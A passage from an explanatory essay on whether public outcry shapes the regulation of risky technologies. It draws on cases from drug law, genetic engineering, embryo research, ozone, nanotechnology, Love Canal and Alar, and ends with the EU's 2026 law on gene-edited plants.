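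BSE gave opponents of GM crops a recent example of officials and scientists calling a food safe when it was not, although the disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering. It also drew attention to how food is produced and made people in each member state aware that they depended on regulators in the others. Between 1996 and 1998, the share of British people strongly opposed to GM food rose from 29% to 40%.

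There are reasons not to put too much weight on the BSE scandal as an explanation. The 1990 directive was six years old when the scandal broke, and Danish and Austrian officials had already raised objections under it. Zeneca's tins of genetically modified tomato paste were selling well a few months after the announcement. All the member states shared a food market, but opposition rose by 30 points in Greece and only three in the Netherlands. Stephan suggests that the causation may partly run the other way, with people who dislike a technology becoming less willing to trust its regulators.

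Unlike BSE, StarLink was a regulatory failure that involved GM food, yet Americans stayed confident in their regulators, perhaps because those regulators had not had a recent disaster on the scale of BSE. In Europe, the BSE scandal and the first GM shipments came within the same year, so surveys cannot cleanly separate their effects. BSE probably did more to turn Britain and France against GM crops, which they had supported, than Austria or Denmark, which had been wary from the start.

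## When have risky technologies been regulated without a mass movement?

Governments have set strict rules for several technologies without a mass movement forcing them to. The United States made companies show that drugs were safe before selling them, Britain barred scientists from growing human embryos beyond 14 days, and in 1987 twenty-four countries agreed to cut their use of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. None of these rules followed protests on anything like the scale of those against nuclear power.

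The public usually played some part, though. In American drug law, news of deaths and birth defects had some of the effect that protest had elsewhere. Scientists led the way on genetic engineering, embryo research and the ozone layer, but other people became involved in all three. Nanotechnology is the closest to a case without outside pressure, since officials wrote rules for it when most people had barely heard of it.

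### Deaths in place of a movement

By the early 1930s the American drug law of 1906 was out of date. It dealt mainly with false labels and adulteration, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could usually act only once a product was on sale. In March 1933 a group made up mostly of FDA officials and government lawyers began drafting a replacement. Cavers, a law professor who advised the group, describes its work in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, had started the project, but most of the ideas came from the FDA. Senator Royal Copeland, who introduced the bill that June, later admitted that he had not read all of it.

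The bill that became the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act received little public attention. By Cavers's count, the *New York Times* put it on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He thought that newspapers and magazines ignored it largely because they feared losing advertising. The law forbade the FDA to spend public money on lobbying Congress, so its officials put together an exhibition of products that they could not keep off the market. A columnist named it the "Chamber of Horrors". One of the products was Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that could be fatal to diabetics who took it instead of insulin. A few national women's organisations also lobbied for the bill for years, but industry witnesses greatly outnumbered them at the hearings.

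In the autumn of 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee had dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. It had checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, which the law did not require. The FDA could seize the medicine only because it was sold as an elixir but contained no alcohol. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts how nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the medicine. They and local health officials recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, publicly blamed the weak law, and in June 1938 Congress passed a new one that required companies to show a drug was safe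 before selling it.

In *Reputation and Power*, a history of the FDA, Daniel Carpenter argues that officials and their allies in Congress were the main force behind the 1938 law, because they shaped how people understood the deaths. He disputes the usual explanation that politicians acted because the deaths outraged the public. An earlier paper, *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007), observes that scholars now routinely explain new regulation this way. According to Asterisk's review of *Reputation and Power*, the deaths got limited coverage at first because the victims were mostly African-American men, whom the press largely ignored. Public sympathy grew after a report that the Department of Agriculture had helped to write drew attention to the death of a young white girl. But Carpenter also told WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA* that the agency's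 powers had needed both a sense of crisis and public trust in the agency.

According to Cavers's chronology, the Senate had passed the bill in March 1937, months before anyone took the elixir, but the House had not acted on it. He thought that throughout the five years some law was almost certain to pass, because manufacturers feared that defeating every bill would make customers distrust their brands. But the earlier versions did not require companies to get new drugs cleared before sale, and he thought the disaster could well have happened under any of them. The officials' long preparation probably explains why a law passed in 1938, and the deaths explain its most important clause, the clearance requirement. The deaths may also have made the House act sooner.

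Asterisk reports that the FDA had been seeking the power to approve drugs for some time before 1937. Cavers recalls that the drafters had to work within the existing system of policing products after sale, and he doubted that Congress would have accepted anything more ambitious. Both accounts could be right if officials wanted this power but saw no chance of getting it.

The deaths did little to strengthen the rest of the bill. In March 1938, months after the scandal broke, Congress left control of drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, which had weak sanctions and was the regulator that makers of proprietary medicines preferred. In June the House voted to let companies challenge the new regulations in any of more than 80 district courts. Apple growers had lobbied for this because they wanted to contest limits on insecticide residues, and the final law included a milder version.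 Without the deaths, Congress would probably still have passed a new drug law within a few years, but one that let companies keep selling untested drugs.

The thalidomide scandal of 1962 had less to do with the drug law that followed than it might seem. Thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women also took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in Europe and Australia. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had declined to approve it for sale in the United States, under a power Congress created in 1938. Senator Estes Kefauver was already struggling to pass a drug reform bill that the FDA had helped to draft. On 15 July 1962, a front-page story in the *Washington Post* called Kelsey the "heroine" who had kept a bad drug off the market. Until then, most Americans had known nothing about thalidomide's effects, although Germany and Britain had withdrawn it eight months earlier, according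 to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. Carpenter found that Kefauver's own subcommittee had leaked the story to help the bill. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the drug amendments by October.

The main effect of the 1962 amendments was to make companies prove that a drug worked, as the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of the FDA, points out. But thalidomide's problem was its safety, and American law already required drugs to be safe. Kefauver and the FDA had used alarm about safety to pass a requirement for efficacy. Other parts of the amendments fitted the scandal better. Under the 1938 Act, an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not act in time, as the FDA's own history explains, so Kelsey had to keep finding reasons to ask for more data. After 1962, a company had to wait for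 the agency's approval. Kefauver's bill would probably have failed that year without the story in the *Post*, and the efficacy requirement seems unlikely to have passed soon afterwards, because the public had so little interest in it.

### Scientists who moved first

Scientists called for a pause in genetic engineering in 1974 without any protest prompting them. Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, was new and little known outside the field. Paul Berg of Stanford and his colleagues worried that it might make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics, or move cancer-causing genes into harmless microbes. They asked other researchers to suspend the riskiest experiments, and most agreed. In February 1975, a group made up almost entirely of life scientists met at Asilomar in California and proposed matching laboratory precautions to the risk of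 each experiment. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents, which seems to have helped them agree. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its June 1976 guidelines on their proposals.

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that Asilomar, which many people cite as proof that scientists can regulate themselves, was only a small part of the story. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on recombinant DNA research, which concerned his city because Harvard and MIT are there. A review board of residents then met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban on the research if it could not agree on rules the city council would accept. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that went beyond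 the NIH's requirements, with a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Citizens in Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and several other university towns also debated the federal rules instead of simply adopting them.

The NIH had finished its guidelines before Vellucci's hearing, so American laboratories would have had much the same national rules without the opposition in Cambridge. But the guidelines bound only researchers who received NIH money, while the ordinance covered research anywhere in the city. This difference mattered more as biotechnology companies moved to Cambridge. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have extended the rules to private companies nationally, but it passed none of them, partly because scientists lobbied against them.

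British embryo research was more contentious, and much of the organised pressure came from people who wanted a ban. In 1982, four years after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born, the government asked Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry. Its 1984 report recommended a licensing body and a 14-day limit on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory. About 14 days after fertilisation, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking the future axis of the body, and the embryo can no longer normally split into twins. Warnock wanted the law to specify a number of days because anyone could count them, whereas scientists might argue about a stage of development. Three of the inquiry's 16 members opposed all research on embryos.

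Anti-abortion groups campaigned against the Warnock report, and in February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have stopped embryo research. The bill's opponents used parliamentary procedure to delay it until time ran out. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority, which applied the report's 14-day limit without a law, and scientists and patients founded a group called Progress to defend the research. In April 1990, MPs chose the 14-day limit over a ban by 364 to 193.

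Parliament therefore adopted the committee's rule, and the campaign against it mostly caused delay. Without opposition, MPs would probably have adopted much the same limit several years earlier. But a final vote in 1985, when opponents were strongest, might well have led to a ban on the research. The delay gave scientists time to show how the research could be used. Days before the 1990 vote, a London team reported the first pregnancies from embryos it had tested to avoid inherited disease.

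### Who saved the ozone layer?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once put in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The theory got heavy press coverage in the United States, and many shoppers stopped buying aerosols. Some firms gave up CFC propellants before any law required it, and the federal government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Attention then faded, much as Downs's cycle would predict, while other uses of CFCs continued.

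The political scientist Peter Haas gives most of the credit for the later international rules to an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share a view of a problem and advise governments on it. In his account, atmospheric scientists and officials who trusted their findings had influence inside the Environmental Protection Agency, the State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme. They persuaded the American government to demand deep cuts in CFCs and helped persuade DuPont, the largest producer. Such experts had less influence in Britain and France, whose governments resisted strict limits and stayed closer to their chemical companies. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

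Haas can explain why governments with access to the same science took different positions. But public campaigns also affected those positions. American companies had already lost most of the aerosol market, which gave them reason to want limits on foreign rivals too. They also expected more rules at home. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 and obtained a deadline for deciding whether to regulate further. In 1986 an alliance of American CFC producers and users dropped its opposition to international limits.

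Experts had not achieved any cuts before 1985. The Vienna Convention, signed in March of that year, committed governments to cooperate on research but did not require them to reduce anything. Two months later, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal negotiators formally left the "ozone hole" out of their discussions because nobody had yet proved its cause, but Karen Litfin, another political scientist, argues that it still made precaution seem reasonable. The hole cannot have been the only reason governments agreed to cuts at Montreal, since the scientific models and the American companies' position also changed between the two agreements.

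Campaigning also mattered after Montreal, particularly in Britain. In 1988 Friends of the Earth campaigned against CFC aerosols, and the main British manufacturers promised to stop using CFCs. The next year the government, which had resisted strong cuts before Montreal, hosted an international conference on saving the ozone layer. Without the boycotts and the ozone hole, the expert network would probably still have obtained a treaty limiting CFCs, but later and with smaller cuts.

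### The controversy that never came

Many people expected nanotechnology, the making of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre, to face the kind of public opposition that GM food had. In 2003 the ETC Group, which had also campaigned against GM crops, called for a moratorium on making new nanomaterials. The same year British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared tiny self-copying robots would reduce the world to "grey goo", though he denied having used the phrase. Companies had reason to worry, and *The Role of Private Politics* (2011), a chapter in a book on nanotechnology, uses the industry's troubles over GM food in Europe as a cautionary example.

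Nanotechnology drew little protest. American surveys repeatedly found that most people had heard little or nothing about it. In 2006 about 100 people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a sealant spray called Magic Nano. The incident could have been the technology's first focusing event, but tests showed that the spray contained no nanoparticles. French activists disrupted a series of official public debates in 2009 and 2010 without starting a larger movement.

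Governments regulated nanomaterials anyway, mostly in Europe. Since 2013 the EU has required cosmetics companies to print "nano" beside nanomaterial ingredients on the label and to notify the European Commission before selling most products that contain them. It extended the labelling to food at the end of 2014, and since 2020 companies registering chemicals have had to give specific safety information about any nanoscale forms. New nanomaterials in food need approval, but for most other uses the main duties are testing and disclosure. American regulators relied more on existing law. The Environmental Protection Agency treated carbon nanotubes as new chemicals, so makers had to notify it before production. In 2017 it ordered companies to report which nanomaterials they made and what they knew about the risks.

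There was so little outcry over nanotechnology that these rules would probably have been much the same without it. The earlier outcry over GM food may have mattered more. In a 2004 report to the British government, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, with the GM dispute in mind, recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances and that the public be consulted early. If officials feared a similar dispute, protest against GM food influenced the rules on nanotechnology without a mass movement against nanotechnology itself. This is hard to test, because officials may write the same rule whether they fear protest or are simply cautious. The United States, where GM food had caused regulators much less trouble, adopted lighter rules for nanomaterials than the EU. But by then the EU was stricter about chemicals in general, which could explain the difference on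 its own.

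## Does a public outcry get the rules it asks for, and are they good rules?

Alarm about thalidomide in 1962 helped Congress pass a rule that drugs must work, although people had feared that drugs were unsafe. Political scientists in Britain compared public and press demands with what governments then did, and found only a loose connection. American legal scholars, by contrast, argued that governments give in to frightened voters far too readily, and that the resulting rules waste money and sometimes lives. If the connection is as loose as the British work suggests, rules driven by panic should be rarer than the American scholars feared.

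### Nine British risks

In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin compared how Britain handled nine risks. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019) lists them: dangerous dogs, radon in homes and in workplaces, benzene in the air and in workplaces, released paedophiles, traffic on local roads, and pesticide residues in food and in drinking water. For each risk, Hood and his colleagues examined how officials gathered information, set standards and got people to change their behaviour. They also considered how much regulation there was, who ran it and what attitudes those people had.

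They tested three explanations for the differences. The market-failure explanation predicts that the state steps in only where people cannot easily find out about a risk, avoid it or sue over it, and does no more than necessary. A householder can buy a radon test but a shopper cannot see pesticide on a lettuce, so this explanation predicts that the state will do more about pesticide. The public-opinion explanation predicts that regulation will follow what voters and newspapers care about. The interest-group explanation predicts rules that suit whoever is best organised.

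Market failure theory predicted regulation poorly. *Explaining risk regulation regimes* (Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, 1999) tested it on four of the risks, and only the rules on dogs came close to the prediction. For the other three, the state did more than the theory predicted in some respects and less in others. Press attention was little better as a predictor. Lodge (2011) reports in *Risk, Regulation and Crisis* that the book found little evidence that the media attention a risk got was related to how Britain regulated it.

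Even so, Hood and colleagues concluded in the 1999 paper that public opinion and organised interests both seemed to shape the rules, sometimes in opposite directions. If a newspaper campaign and an industry lobby roughly cancel each other out, coverage will look as if it had no effect. Opinion may also influence one part of a regime but not the rest.

Growing public concern about paedophiles in 1990s Britain led to a register of sex offenders, but the public was not allowed to read it. A 1997 law made the police record the names and addresses of people convicted of sexual offences against children. Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, describe how the authorities resisted demands to publish the names, which some American states did, because they feared that vigilantes would drive offenders into hiding, where they could not be supervised. The agencies also started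 making decisions jointly and following written checklists. This helped them share information, but it also meant that no single official would take the blame if an offender reoffended.

The market-failure explanation fits the Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 surprisingly well, given that people often cite it as a law passed in a panic. Pedestrians can't vet a stranger's dog or easily avoid it, so there is a case for the state to step in, and a hasty law can still address that gap. Parliament passed the Act after a series of attacks that year. Weir (2024), in *Dangerous Dogs*, sees the same reflex in September 2023, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised to ban another type of dog. Spark (2023), in *Striking the balance*, thinks the Act wrongly treats the dogs themselves as the problem, but notes that Hood considered it less of a failure than its reputation suggests.

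Lodge and Hood, in *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies?*, compared dog laws across Western Europe and found that a single bite can force ministers to act. But the ministers' response in Germany and Britain depended on each country's institutions.

The book covers nine risks in one country, too few to separate three overlapping explanations. Few of these risks provoked a campaign as large as the one against GM food, so the book is better evidence about everyday regulation than about major controversies.

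### What newspapers demanded after food scandals

Lodge then asked whether governments at least move in the direction the press pushes. He studied food scandals in three countries between 2005 and 2009. In Germany, a mushroom picker found incriminating papers in a forest, and the police then discovered rotten meat in a Munich store. Denmark had contaminated raspberries and then rotten meat. In the United States, people fell ill from spinach, hot peppers and peanuts.

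He collected claims in the press about what should be done, 508 in Germany, 406 in the United States and 261 in Denmark, and sorted them using a scheme from the anthropologist Mary Douglas. He classed calls for more inspectors, stronger powers or tougher penalties as "hierarchical", calls for consumer information and self-regulation as "individualist", and calls for professional standards and cooperation as "egalitarian". The "fatalist" category covered calls for surprise, such as unannounced inspections, and doubts that anything would work.

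Hierarchical claims dominated everywhere, although an explanation based on national culture would predict that Americans would ask for market remedies and Danes for cooperation. Hierarchical claims made up more than 80% of claims in Denmark, nearly 60% in Germany and between 50% and about 60% in the United States, depending on the scandal.

The governments responded differently. Denmark increased inspections and raised penalties, and the responsible minister resigned. In Germany, the federal and state governments agreed a 13-point plan within a week, but it mostly extended a shift already under way towards concentrating inspections where the hazards were greatest. American regulators at first issued voluntary guidelines for spinach, and Californian growers set up a scheme to certify themselves. After the peanut scandal and a change of president, the House of Representatives voted to strengthen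 the FDA's powers, but the bill then sat in the Senate for more than a year. The speed of these responses had little to do with the harm, since apparently nobody died in the German scandal and the peanuts killed eight people.

This is good evidence that an outcry does not dictate the rule, though it has limits. "Tighter control" is a broad category that could include a plan for better-targeted inspections. The Danish claims came from only two newspapers. Lodge looked only at scandals, so he cannot show what these governments would have done without one. The German case does resemble the American drug laws and the European crop law of 2001, where officials used a scandal to get measures that some of them already wanted.

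### Breyer's vicious circle

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, thought public alarm had far too much influence on American rules. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he accuses regulators of three faults. The first is tunnel vision, in which an agency pursues its goal so single-mindedly that the last bit of safety costs far more than it is worth. The second is choosing which hazards to tackle more or less at random. The third is inconsistency, since agencies put very different values on a life and often ignore the risks their own rules create. A review in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology repeats his example of sewage disposal rules that would have saved one life every five years but encouraged cities to burn the waste, which would have caused two extra cancer deaths every year.

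Breyer's best-known example of tunnel vision came from a case he had heard as a judge, about a 34-acre waste site near Kingston, New Hampshire. The site was a swamp where no children played, and its soil was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts on 70 days a year. The last stage of the clean-up would have cost $9.3 million and raised that to 245 days.

Breyer blamed these faults on a vicious circle. Most people misjudge the size of risks because rare, dramatic ones frighten them. Congress responds by giving agencies rigid instructions. The agencies have poor data on small doses of chemicals, so they fill the gaps with cautious assumptions, which produce high estimates of risk. People become more frightened when they hear the estimates, or notice that experts disagree and trust them less, and Congress responds again. He wanted to break the circle with a small, prestigious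 and independent agency that could move money from trivial risks to serious ones.

### How a scare spreads

Breyer's circle starts with people misjudging risk, but it doesn't explain why millions make the same mistake at once. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) try to explain this in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. They start from the availability heuristic, the well-known psychological finding that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. A vivid story therefore makes a danger seem common.

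Kuran and Sunstein describe two ways that belief in a danger spreads. In an informational cascade, people adopt the belief because others seem to hold it. In a reputational cascade, they go along with it to avoid disapproval. Suppose two neighbours say that the ground under their street is poisonous. A third doubts it but says nothing, because he doesn't want to seem callous. A fourth now hears only worried people and becomes afraid, although she would have felt safe if the third had spoken up. Both cascades make the danger more prominent in conversation and the news, so it comes to mind more easily and seems more believable. Campaigners who understand this process, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, try to start it. In the end, politicians who privately think the risk is small find it safer to vote for action.

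Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste in an old canal there, then covered it and sold the land to the school board for a dollar. The city built houses and a school around the canal. After years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed in 1976. In early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, though it did not consider them threatening.

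That summer a resident named Lois Gibbs read alarming newspaper stories and began going door to door. In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and recommended moving pregnant women and children under two. Gibbs demanded to know what the chemicals would do to everybody else. The governor, who was fighting for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. By then, anyone who questioned the danger risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980 somebody leaked a study, not yet reviewed by other scientists, that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Residents held two EPA officials hostage, and President Carter ordered the relocation of about 700 more families.

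In December 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the work. Kuran and Sunstein say later studies discredited the chromosome findings and found no abnormal pattern of illness. They also say the money could have saved many more lives elsewhere, for instance by improving people's diets. They acknowledge that the EPA had been drafting such a law before the publicity began, but consider the publicity crucial to its passage.

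The Alar scare was quicker. Growers sprayed Alar on apples to keep them on the tree longer. Alar contained small amounts of a substance that caused tumours in rodents at high doses. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council estimated that Alar would cause cancer in about one exposed preschool child in 4,200. The television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones, and the actress Meryl Streep founded a campaign group. Schools stopped serving apples. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, but sales had already collapsed, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The manufacturer withdrew Alar within the year.

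### Disputed facts

Both stories depend on the danger having been small, which people still dispute. The senator who opened a later U.S. Senate hearing on Superfund called the effects on Love Canal's residents tragic. CHEJ's *From the Files of a Whistleblower* states that the waste caused birth defects, miscarriages and cancer, but Gibbs founded CHEJ, and the memoir is not a health study. A better reason to doubt that the danger was small is that a few hundred families are too few for researchers to detect a moderate rise in rare diseases. A follow-up by New York's health department, published in 2011, did find more premature births than expected in the neighbourhood before the evacuation. Officials in 1978 had to decide without knowing how great the danger was, and moving pregnant women away from a leaking chemical dump seems a sensible precaution.

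That does not justify spending billions at other sites. The Center for American Progress and the Center for Progressive Reform defended Superfund by pointing out that one American in four lives within three miles of a site, but that figure does not measure how many people drink water contaminated by the waste.

The EPA had announced before the *60 Minutes* broadcast that it intended to end Alar's use on food, so the outcry mainly sped up a decision regulators had already made. In a footnote, Kuran and Sunstein mention two scientists who defended the evidence against Alar. The agency later estimated that Alar would cause one cancer in every 250,000 exposed children. For the number of children the campaigners considered, that means 80 to 100 cancers, so their estimate of 4,700 to 6,200 was a huge exaggeration. Still, perhaps a hundred children with cancer is a reason to stop using a chemical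 that mostly made apples look better.

Kuran and Sunstein say they chose their cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases can't show how common harmful cascades are. They also accept that cascades can do good by forcing attention to a neglected problem, or can spread false reassurance. The British comparisons suggest that heavy coverage does not usually lead to a matching rule, at least in Britain. Scares like these are probably real but unusual, and may be more common in the United States, where courts, Congress and agencies can all act on them.

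### Is the public wrong about risk?

Experiments support Breyer's view that people often ignore how likely a harm is. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) described the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water to people in vivid terms and asked what they would pay to eliminate that risk. A tenfold difference in the risk did not change their answers. In another experiment, people wanted the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful electric shock as a certain one.

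The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that much of the disagreement between experts and the public arises because the public means more by "risk" than a number of deaths. In surveys that he and his colleagues ran in the late 1970s, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Yet ordinary people could estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked to. Baldwin, Hutter and Rothstein, in *Risk Regulation, Management and Compliance*, list other things people consider, including whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe, whether those exposed chose it or can control it, and whether somebody is to blame. The families at Love Canal had not chosen to live beside chemical waste, and they could name the company that had dumped it.

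The experts' figures also contain value judgements. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an environmentalist newsletter, cited Breyer's admission that regulators fill gaps in the data with "default assumptions", and called these assumptions political judgements. The criticism has merit, because scientists can report what a high dose does to a rat, but how cautious to be about a low dose in a child is partly a moral question.

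Slovic's argument gives a government good reason to spend more on preventing deaths from imposed risks than deaths from chosen ones, but it is a much weaker defence of a factual error. Parents who believed the risk was one in 4,200 might well have felt differently about a risk of one in 250,000, even if they still disliked having it imposed on them.

In a 2006 review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan, Slovic and two others took the criticism further. They argued that people's beliefs about risk follow their ideas about how society should work, which they classified with a version of the scheme Lodge later applied to newspapers. People who value individual freedom and respect for authority tend to doubt that industry is dangerous, while egalitarians readily believe it. In their view, a fight about nuclear power is therefore partly a fight about values. If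 a government leaves the decision to a panel of experts, as Breyer and Sunstein would like, it treats one side's values as ignorance and removes them from democratic debate.

Sunstein replied that values often affect beliefs through the errors he had described, and that a democracy should respect people's values without acting on their mistakes about facts. His reply works better for Alar, where the dispute was mostly about the size of the risk, than for nuclear power, where people could agree on the likely deaths and still disagree about whether to build plants.

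### Hazards nobody worries about

Breyer, Kuran and Sunstein worried mainly about too much alarm, but too little can leave real hazards neglected, and officials are as prone to it as the public. *Neglected Risk Regulation* (Rothstein 2002) examines radon in British workplaces. The government's advisers estimated that radon contributed to about 2,500 lung cancers a year, perhaps 250 of them from exposure at work, which was close to the number of people killed in workplace accidents. Some scientists thought these figures too high. Rules had been in place since 1985, yet inspectors had seen test results from fewer than 10,000 of 110,000 workplaces. A test cost about £160 and repairs about £1,500, but most inspectors knew little about radon, no employer was obviously to blame for it, and neither the public nor the unions were asking about it.

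Until 1995, inspectors did a poor job of enforcing the bans on cattle offal that could carry BSE, partly because the government's repeated reassurances misled them about the danger.

A made-up example shows the harm both errors can do. Suppose a safety agency has £10 million to spend on three hazards, but can usefully spend only £6 million of it on the gas.

| Hazard | News stories | Deaths prevented per £1m | Spending that follows the news | Deaths prevented | Spending that saves most lives | Deaths prevented |
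|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical in food | 80 | 0.1 | £8m | 0.8 | £0 | 0 |
| Dangerous road junctions | 20 | 2 | £2m | 4 | £4m | 8 |
| Gas in homes | 0 | 5 | £0 | 0 | £6m | 30 |
| Total | 100 | | £10m | 4.8 | £10m | 38 |

Spending according to news coverage prevents about five deaths instead of 38, and most of the difference comes from the gas, which gets no coverage. The table treats all deaths alike, which Slovic would object to. Even if the public thought a death from the chemical ten times as bad as any other, £1 million spent on the chemical would count as preventing one death, still fewer than the same sum would prevent if spent on the junctions or the gas. The example assumes that the agency knows these figures, though with chemicals it often has to guess. It also assumes that spending matches news coverage exactly, which the British comparisons suggest it seldom does.

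Press attention can also push regulators to address hazards they have neglected. British food inspectors paid almost no attention to chemicals leaching from plastic packaging until the 1990s, when new European rules arrived and well-publicised investigations found high levels. An agency as insulated from the public as Breyer wanted would have to notice such hazards without the help of press attention.

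## Do rules won under public pressure last once attention fades?

Most of the people who marched against reactors in the 1970s or boycotted GM food in the 1990s stopped long ago, but many of the rules they helped win remained in force for decades. In 2025 and 2026, European governments loosened some of these rules and kept others. Two theories from political science help explain why rules can outlast public attention. One is about who still follows an issue after most people stop, and the other is about why people stop asking for more.

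### When few people are watching

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls policy-making on issues few voters follow "quiet politics", and argues that organised business usually prevails there. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Many people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the public rarely notices the rules, so political parties and legislatures mostly leave them alone. The book's main finding, stated in its chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2012), is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

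Managers have fairly ordinary advantages on issues that get little public attention. Officials rely on their expertise, governments refer technical questions to committees on which firms are well represented, and journalists like businesspeople who give good quotes. Culpepper (2021) adds in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that strong Danish unions also benefit from deals made in private.

These advantages shrink when an issue becomes prominent. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011) recounts that accounting firms' conflicts of interest were a dull subject until the energy company Enron collapsed. Congress then passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which the Republican majority in the House had opposed weeks earlier.

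In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested whether scandals make voters want stricter rules. In 2020 they ran survey experiments with 27,673 people in six countries, using language from news reports of real bank scandals. Reading about a scandal increased support for financial regulation. When they repeated the experiment with different scandals, the result held overall and in four of the six countries. Anger accounted for at least part of the effect, according to a project report on CORDIS, the EU's research database.

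The effect probably depends on people not having already made up their minds. According to a Prospect review of a later book by Culpepper and Lee, scandals do little where opinion has hardened, as it has on climate change in the United States. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in 2022, Republicans and Democrats never agreed on what the scandal meant.

The experiments measured opinion soon after people had read the news, so they can't show how long a rule survives. American banking law offers one example. Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act in 2010, while voters were still angry about the financial crisis. In 2018, when the public was paying much less attention, Congress raised the threshold for automatically applying the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had lobbied for a higher threshold, had about $210 billion when it failed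 in March 2023. Most of the 2010 Act was still in force at that time.

### Why people stop asking

Christopher Wlezien, in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), explains why demand for a policy can fall even when nobody has changed their mind. When a pollster asks whether the government should do more, people compare what they want with what they think they have. Wlezien wrote this as R = P* − P, where R is people's demand for more, P* is the policy they want, and P is the policy they have.

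Suppose we score the rules on a technology from 0 (none) to 100 (a total ban). If people want 70 and the rules are at 30, demand for stricter rules is 40. If a new law raises the rules to 65, demand falls to 5. A poll would then show that most of the concern had gone, even though people still want 70. If the government later cuts the rules to 45, demand should rise to 25. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence spending and on a group of social programmes, where support for more spending fell after spending had risen.

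Under the thermostatic model of public opinion, a popular rule should be safe because weakening it would revive public demand for it. This protection depends on people noticing the change. Voters may well notice a large cut in defence spending, but few read amendments to seed law. If Culpepper is right, a government can loosen a technical rule a long way before the public reacts.

### Europe's new law on gene-edited crops

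Most early GM crops carried a gene from a species they could not breed with, such as a bacterium. Newer tools, including CRISPR, can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place or insert a gene from a plant that breeders could have crossed with it. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the newer ways of altering a plant's own DNA fell under the GM law of 2001. The ruling extended the strict rules to a new technology without a public outcry like that of the late 1990s.

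A 2021 European Commission study concluded that the old law did not suit these plants, and the Commission proposed a new one in 2023. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional deal in December 2025. Parliament approved it without amendment on 17 June 2026. The new law entered into force that July but applies only from July 2028.

The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that nature or ordinary breeding could also have produced. Breeders may substitute or insert up to 20 DNA letters in one place, or delete any number, but may make no more than three such changes in any sequence that codes for a protein. Under certain conditions, they may also insert longer stretches of DNA from plants they could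 have crossed with the one they are changing. The total limit is 20 changes for each copy of the genome, so a potato, which has four copies, could have 80. All other plants made with these techniques are in category 2.

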